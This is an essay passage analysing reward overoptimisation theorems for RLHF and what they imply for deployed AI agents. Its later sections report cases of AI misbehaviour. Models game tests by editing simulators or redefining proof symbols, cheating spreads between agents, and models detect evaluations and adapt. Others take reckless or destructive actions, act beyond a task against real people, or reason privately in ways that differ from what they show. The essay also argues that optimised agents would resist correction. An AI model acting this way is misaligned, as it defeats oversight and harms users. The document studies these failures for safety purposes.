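Here k is the two-outcome KL divergence from the discussion of distance limits, measured in bits, and v is the value of maximising a random reward, plus half its standard deviation. A capable agent has some chance of being able to bring about each outcome, averaged over environments, and the attainability, a, is the highest of these averages. Dividing by a accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible, which means the proxy has to identify good ones for many situations.

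If V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, k is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A ranking of nine responses contains at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts contain at most about 610,000 bits. But a reward model built on a pretrained language model also draws on what people have written, and that information counts towards the total.

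Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, with terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Their estimate is of the bits needed to describe one outcome in full. But k depends on the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is far smaller if safe outcomes are common.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models do generalise. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the models ranked the policy's own responses better than chance.

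A second version of the theorem allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes into categories. Rewards are the same within a category and independent between categories, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching a category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But if even one broad category, such as "the power grid keeps running as it does now", can be reached in half of all environments, the bound falls to 8 bits.

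Their example shows why they expect the problem to be hard. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

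A KL-regularised policy doesn't meet the theorem's premise of exact maximisation, and the same paper proves a positive result for such policies, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some β above zero give a policy that does better than the best uninformed one. This requires that the uninformed policies that are best on average sometimes differ in value. The result doesn't identify the proxy or the β, and the improvement may be tiny. The reference policy is a random choice among the best uninformed policies, not a language model.

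### One misjudged state can be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers the setting closest to RLHF. One of its optimisers multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k · value), where k is the optimising power, and rescales. This is the formula for π* with k = 1/β. The paper defines a proxy as catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every kind of optimiser, true value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit.

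In a finite world where no state is perfect, optimising a proxy that misjudges one state can be catastrophic. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. If both trains go straight on, the true value is 0.9. If only one train turns, the value is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. The proxy gives the right value to every state except the crash, which it scores at 1, so with unlimited optimisation the trains always crash.

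At a finite β, the optimal policy still depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy causes a crash once in a million times and otherwise sends both trains straight on. At β = 0.05, the exactly optimal policy crashes them about once in 135,000 times. A crash becomes the more likely result only when β is below about 0.007.

Cross and colleagues also show that two natural safeguards have limits. The first is to test the proxy more strictly. They prove that in a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy will pass the test, however rare and small the errors it allows. Such a proxy can have a narrow spike at the worst state, like the overrated one-in-a-million response in the earlier example.

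The other safeguard is to include every feature that people value. In the happiness example, a proxy that counts both features but gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty still drives beauty to zero. More generally, if the set of possible states is bounded, a proxy that counts every feature can lead to any state where no feature can rise without another falling. The damage depends on the worst of those states. In the example, that state is worth 4.25, so a badly weighted proxy ends no worse than one that ignores beauty.

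These results prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their spiked proxy is not particularly natural. Estimating the probability that training produces a catastrophic proxy would require knowing which reward functions it tends to produce. More encouragingly, one of their theorems implies that if 500 of 1,000 states are perfect, a proxy has to misjudge at least 501 states to be catastrophic, as long as the true values include at least three different numbers.

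### Does uncertainty justify a limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the strongest conclusion of these papers, that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. It starts with what it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model achieves the best possible value of its objective across all the situations it will face. The assumption fails because networks are limited, data are finite and training is imperfect. But failing to maximise a good objective isn't dangerous in itself, since the model may just be less useful.

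The argument for danger therefore depends on the tails of the proxy's error. El-Mhamdi and others proved, for certain families of distributions, that stronger optimisation keeps helping if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, but can become harmful if the error has the heavier tail. Nobody can measure which case applies because the true goal can't be written down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the harmful case a plausible default because the objective of a general-purpose system leaves many dimensions along which errors can grow. It adds that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a strongly optimised agent would resist correction.

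This is a plausibility argument, not a theorem about language models. Not knowing how heavy the tails are isn't evidence that the error has the heavier one, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. If the developer clips the proxy reward and true rewards are bounded, the loss is bounded too, although it may still be large. The paper suggests stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, but nobody can tell whether a chosen limit is safe without knowing where optimisation turns harmful.

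### Are preferences the wrong target?

A different objection would apply even to a perfectly safe optimiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that human preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. It criticises the "preferentist" approach, which describes people as maximisers of a utility function, holds AI to the same standard of rationality, and defines alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. The paper applies this criticism to DPO by name, because DPO drops the separate reward model but still assumes that a reward describes what people want.

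A single reward can't represent two options that a person is unable to compare. Suppose someone choosing between careers in law and music picks each half of the time, because they see no common scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two careers equal rewards. If this person would also choose law with a slightly higher salary over ordinary law 90% of the time, the model predicts that they would choose the better-paid law career over music 90% of the time. But they might still be evenly split between better-paid law and music, in which case no single set of rewards fits all three choices.

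Preferences also change, and they depend on context and on other people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates them. If so, measuring how well a system satisfies preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has changed what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an incentive of this kind. If an assistant's reward depends on its current instructions and it maximises total reward over time, it can get more reward by persuading users to give it easier instructions. The usual J doesn't create this incentive, because it averages over prompts that the policy can't influence. Training over long conversations could create it.

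They accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. For general-purpose assistants, they propose the standard of a good assistant, which helps a person understand a hard choice without pushing them towards one option and refuses to harm others. In their view, RLHF already works partly like this, since raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

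They also discuss giving an agent incomplete preferences. The agent would rank outcomes within a fixed schedule of tasks but have no preference between schedules, so it would have no steady motive to manipulate its instructions. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent at scale.

When people's preferences conflict, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standards to come from an agreement between them instead of an average of their preferences. For example, copyright holders might have a veto over copying their work, or developers might give more weight to the raters most affected by a particular harm. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests approximating the agreement that rational, fully informed people would reach, using less demanding methods when time and computing power are short.

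These proposals better describe what the true reward should measure, but they do less to remove the problem of optimising a proxy. A developer who collects judgements of good assistance, fits a score to them and trains a model on that score can still overoptimise the score. The proposals also give no upper limit on how often a trained model would fall short of its standard.

### The case for optimising anyway

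The catastrophe theorems assume that the system reaches or approaches the exact optimum, but the PPO and GRPO runs that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured ended far from it. Developers still shouldn't count on weak optimisation to protect them, because best-of-N came close to the frontier in the same tests and better algorithms would remove that protection. A KL penalty or a cap on the probability ratio still applies when training works perfectly.

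An imperfect reward may also be good enough. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response, its optimum is at most 2ε worse on J than the true optimum, at any β, because replacing one reward with the other changes each policy's J by at most ε. The theorems of Cross and colleagues don't contradict this. They limit how often the proxy is wrong but don't limit how large the error can be, and in the railway example the largest error covers the whole scale from 0 to 1.

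With a KL penalty, the proxy reward doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. If the developer clips the proxy reward and β is not too small, the probability ratio is capped, so very rare responses stay rare however badly the proxy misjudges them. It is harder to show that the proxy is accurate on the rest, because a sample of responses can't establish that every error is small.

Developers can also revise an objective as errors appear. In the happiness example, suppose happiness starts at 1 and beauty at 4. Rewarding happiness alone can raise the total from 5 to 6.64 before further optimisation lowers it towards 4.25. A designer who changed the reward at the right moment would keep the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps raise true utility if the proxy always contains the features that currently matter most per unit of resource and the robot wastes nothing. If the designer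 can also hold all other features fixed while the robot trades the most important feature against the least important, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop the system when true utility starts to fall, which only requires knowing the direction of change. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes, and the rule also requires that the system let people switch it off. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when updating on the answers prevents catastrophe. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, seeks control over AI systems' options as well as their motivations.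 Errors in a system's objective matter less if limits on its options reduce the damage it can do.

Refusing to optimise also has drawbacks. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the uninformed policy is harmless because it is useless. In the example where happiness and beauty both start at 2, optimising happiness to the end gives a total 2.40 below the ideal but 0.25 above the total from doing nothing. A model can also be unsafe without further optimisation. Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses far less often after Dai and colleagues trained it with a safety constraint.

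### Mathematics and predictions about capability

Some of these disagreements are mathematical. Neth's counterexamples settle which assumptions the resource theorem requires, and the 2ε bound shows that limiting the largest error protects against failures that can occur when only the average error is limited. Whether catastrophic proxies are likely, and not just possible, is partly a mathematical question, but answering it also requires evidence about the reward functions that real training produces.

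The rest depends on how capable AI systems become, especially how much of the world they can change and whether people can notice and correct a mistake in time. The KL divergence measures how unusual a system's choices are, not how serious their consequences are. A chatbot and an agent that controls a power grid could have the same β and the same KL divergence, yet the agent could do far more damage with a few unusual commands. Someone who expects capable agents to act with little supervision has good reason to take the limiting theorems seriously, even though no current language model meets their premises exactly. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a model that developers stop training early and deploy with fixed parameters would behave as if it were still pursuing its objective.

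## Do the theorems cover a deployed system?

Optimality theorems describe one model that gives one response to each prompt, with prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, so they don't settle how a trained model will behave after deployment. Many deployed models are now agents, which take many steps, use tools and read the work of other agents. They can also meet situations that weren't in training, where a theorem about the training prompts doesn't apply.

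### Two optimal policies

Suppose all the training prompts are in English, and the four-response example with the true rewards describes each of them. One policy follows π* in every language. Another follows π* in English but always gives the dangerous answer, D, in Welsh. Both are optimal, because both score 1.504 on J, the highest possible value. The KL penalty doesn't separate them, because it is averaged over the training prompts, and no test on English prompts can distinguish them, however large. If 1% of users write in Welsh, the first policy gives D about once in 820,000 answers, and the second gives it about once in 100.

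A few Welsh prompts in training would help very little. If one training prompt in a million is in Welsh, the dangerous policy is no longer optimal, but it scores only 0.0000068 below the optimum on J.

A real network probably wouldn't behave like this, because it uses the same parameters for every language. But the theorem allows a separate distribution for each prompt, so it implies nothing about how a network generalises.

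### Reward and goals

Goal misgeneralisation is a more plausible version of the problem. A model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that nobody intended. In a simple case from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an agent earns reward only for reaching a certain object, which is the only red one in training, so seeking that object and seeking anything red earn the same reward. If the object is blue after deployment, an agent that learned to seek red objects will skilfully go to the wrong place.

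Turner argues more generally that a trained agent usually won't have reward as its goal. In policy-gradient training, reward makes some actions more likely in certain situations. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens the computations that took it to the bin, and these need not represent reward. Selecting agents for high reward therefore doesn't prove that they pursue it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but didn't make that their main aim.

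He also doubts that convergence theorems apply to real agents, because the theorems assume the learner explores far more than any real agent would. Exploration can make a large difference in the earlier example, where the reference policy gives the overrated response E once in a million answers and the exact optimum gives it 96% of the time. A training run that samples 100,000 responses has a 90% chance of never producing E, and so never directly rewarding it. A run with 10 million samples would almost certainly produce it.

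If Turner is right, the catastrophe theorems are less worrying, since they assume an agent that maximises its proxy. But the argument that a correct reward will produce a model with the right goals is also weaker. Turner accepts that some algorithms might train agents to seek reward, and he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Policy-gradient training could also produce a network that makes its own plans for getting reward.

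### What output probabilities leave open

The optimum π* is a set of probabilities, and any internal process that produces them is equally optimal. One model may refuse a request because it classifies the request as harmful, and another because it predicts that a grader would penalise an answer. They behave identically in training, but the second might comply if its input indicated that nobody was grading.

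Evidence from inside a model can sometimes help. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' private reasoning with their visible behaviour in cases where a model had already reasoned about sabotage and continued with it. The two did not match in 65% of these cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know why. A reward or cost model that scores only the visible response would not detect the mismatch.

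### Alignment as generalisation

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) is mainly about the gap between the training objective and the intended one. They point out that a model can minimise its expected loss exactly, with no statistical or optimisation error, and still fail a requirement that the loss underweights. Their main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate people. It can improve its average score by predicting more precisely where on a wide road people drive, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards.

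They replace the single objective with a distribution over requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function, its own distribution of examples and a maximum acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement. Once the car meets the wide-road requirement, driving even better on wide roads doesn't reduce that probability, so it can't offset a failure on hazards. The developer trains on some requirements and tests on others.

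One of their theorems shows how much testing is enough when losses lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer draws 600 new requirements, tests a finished model on 35 fresh examples of each, and finds the average loss acceptable for every requirement. If the model violated more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1, this result would happen at most 5% of the time. As with the Seldonian test, the proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. Lowering the 1% limit to one in a million would take about 6 million requirements.

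The certificate covers only the developer's chosen distribution of requirements. If no requirement involved Welsh, the dangerous policy in the example would pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a distribution that represents what people want, and warn that a large collection may consist mostly of near-duplicates. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, though the agent might share blind spots with the model under test.

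They also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a model violates. The method provably satisfies every training requirement if some model can satisfy them all by a margin and the learner finds a good enough model for every weighting. It outputs a random choice among many models, so the guarantee doesn't cover each model individually. The theorem also doesn't show that success extends to new requirements. The main question they leave open is how many training requirements that would take.

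### Acting over many steps

The formula for π* can be extended to agents, but not by treating a whole task as one long response, because an agent chooses its actions but not their results. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a gamble with a reward of 4 or −4, each equally likely. Applying the formula to complete outcomes at β = 0.5 would give the gamble a probability of 99.5%, but would also require it to win almost every time, which the agent can't control. The correct method applies the formula to each action's average reward, which is 0 for the gamble, so the optimal policy gambles 12% of the time. In a longer task, the value of an action also includes later rewards and KL penalties, so the optimal policy depends on how the environment responds.

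Small risks accumulate over steps, just as KL divergence accumulates over tokens. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 9.5% chance of taking at least one harmful action in 1,000 steps.

The harm also depends on facts that the prompt may not contain. Anthropic found four incidents in which the prompt for a cybersecurity test described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. A policy's probabilities depend only on the text it receives, so it can't act differently in a simulation and in the real world until that text shows which one it is in. A reward function that scores only text can't distinguish the two cases either.

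AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes AISI made after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring.

### When models recognise tests

HC-RLHF's certificate assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test. Even if they do, a model may behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately suspected it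 was being tested. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Suspecting a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety research, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws and no obvious signs of being a trap.

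A statistical test can become much weaker when a model suspects it is being tested. If 4,000 tests produce no harmful responses, the upper limit on the harm rate is normally 0.075%. Suppose the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects 29% of the tests, the limit rises to about 0.11%. If it suspects 95%, the limit is 1.5%, and if it recognises every test, the results give no limit at all. A model that also suspected tests in real use would do less harm than this calculation allows.

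According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by having other AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use helps with the problem of models detecting tests because the tasks are real, although they may differ from those of outside users.

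### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing a model alone can also miss how models behave in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents to report such problems and not to write code that merely satisfied the tests. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

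When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case. In a theorem about J, the teammate's work is part of the prompt, and a policy that is optimal on prompts without that work can behave in any way on prompts that include it.

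A low rate of cheating by individual agents therefore gives a team little protection. If each of 16 agents independently has a 4% chance of cheating, there is a 48% chance that at least one does, and the others may then copy it.

An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, with none of the work marked as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer therefore can't count 256 agents in a network as 256 independent tests.

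Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment where the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The effect varies between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

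Cheating has started without a planted cheat at least once. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents collaborated on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and had instructions not to cheat. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true without changing its text. The system copied every accepted solution into a shared library, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the work, boycotted it or filed complaints.

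It is less clear how strongly agents influence each other in other real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents that found one message board of exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### What developers rely on

Developers base their safety arguments largely on evidence about the particular model they trained. If a model failed its developer's alignment tests, a proof that its training objective had a unique optimum would not change those results.

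Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview, uses evidence from earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and tests of relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets. Anthropic revised the report three days later to clarify that some of its conclusions cover only failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. A safety case has to state such limits on its scope.

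*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the same model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), describes an automated audit of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and none revealed a particular harm, the upper limit on that harm's rate in similar situations would be 0.26%. Such an audit is therefore more useful for finding many kinds of misbehaviour than for ruling out rare ones. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* adds that alignment tests are harder to design than capability tests because they have to establish what a model will do given the chance, not only what it can do.

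A theorem can still supply a step in a safety case. Suppose a developer shows that the reference policy gives instructions for a certain weapon at most once in a million responses, and that the trained policy is within 0.1 nats of it. The KL inequality proves that the trained policy gives those instructions at most 1.2% of the time. But both premises are measurements on a particular set of prompts, and applying the conclusion to real use requires a third premise, that users' prompts are similar. The proof is certain, but if the developer is 90% confident in each premise, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%.

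For this reason, some of the evidence has to come after release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that safety decisions should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Adding monitors, like adding reward models to an ensemble, helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

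### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proving that a system's effects on the world are acceptable, whatever objective its developer used in training. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

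Suppose an agent controls the drain of a 100-litre tank that now contains 90 litres. According to the world model, between 2 and 5 litres flow in each minute, and the specification forbids overflow. The verifier can approve a proposal to close the drain for one minute, because the tank will then contain at most 95 litres. It rejects a proposal to close the drain for three minutes, because the total could reach 105.

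This proof holds whatever goal the agent learned and whether or not it can recognise a test. It also covers every situation the world model allows, including those nobody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this, because anyone relying on them has to assume that the test inputs are similar enough to those in use. A system that detects features unique to the test could therefore defeat them. They compare the change they want to the history of bridge-building, in which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

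The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If 12 litres a minute can flow in during a storm, more than the model allows, the proof for the one-minute closure is still valid, but the tank can overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating possible effects where feasible. But if the model allowed for 12 litres a minute at all times, the verifier would reject even the one-minute closure, which is usually safe. For a chatbot, the model would have to predict what people do with the answers, which is much harder than predicting the water level in a tank.

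The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or learning a distribution of them. A learned specification could contain the same kinds of error as a learned reward. Such errors might do less harm, because the agent would only have to satisfy the specification, not maximise it, but a capable agent could still find harmful actions that satisfy it.

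Even a precise specification needs protection from the system it constrains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe mathematical proof as an exceptional case in which the test of success can match the goal exactly, provided that the theorem is stated precisely and the proof checker is sound. DeepMind's agents were working on such problems when they changed what the symbols meant and got the grader to accept proofs of statements that the researchers had never intended.
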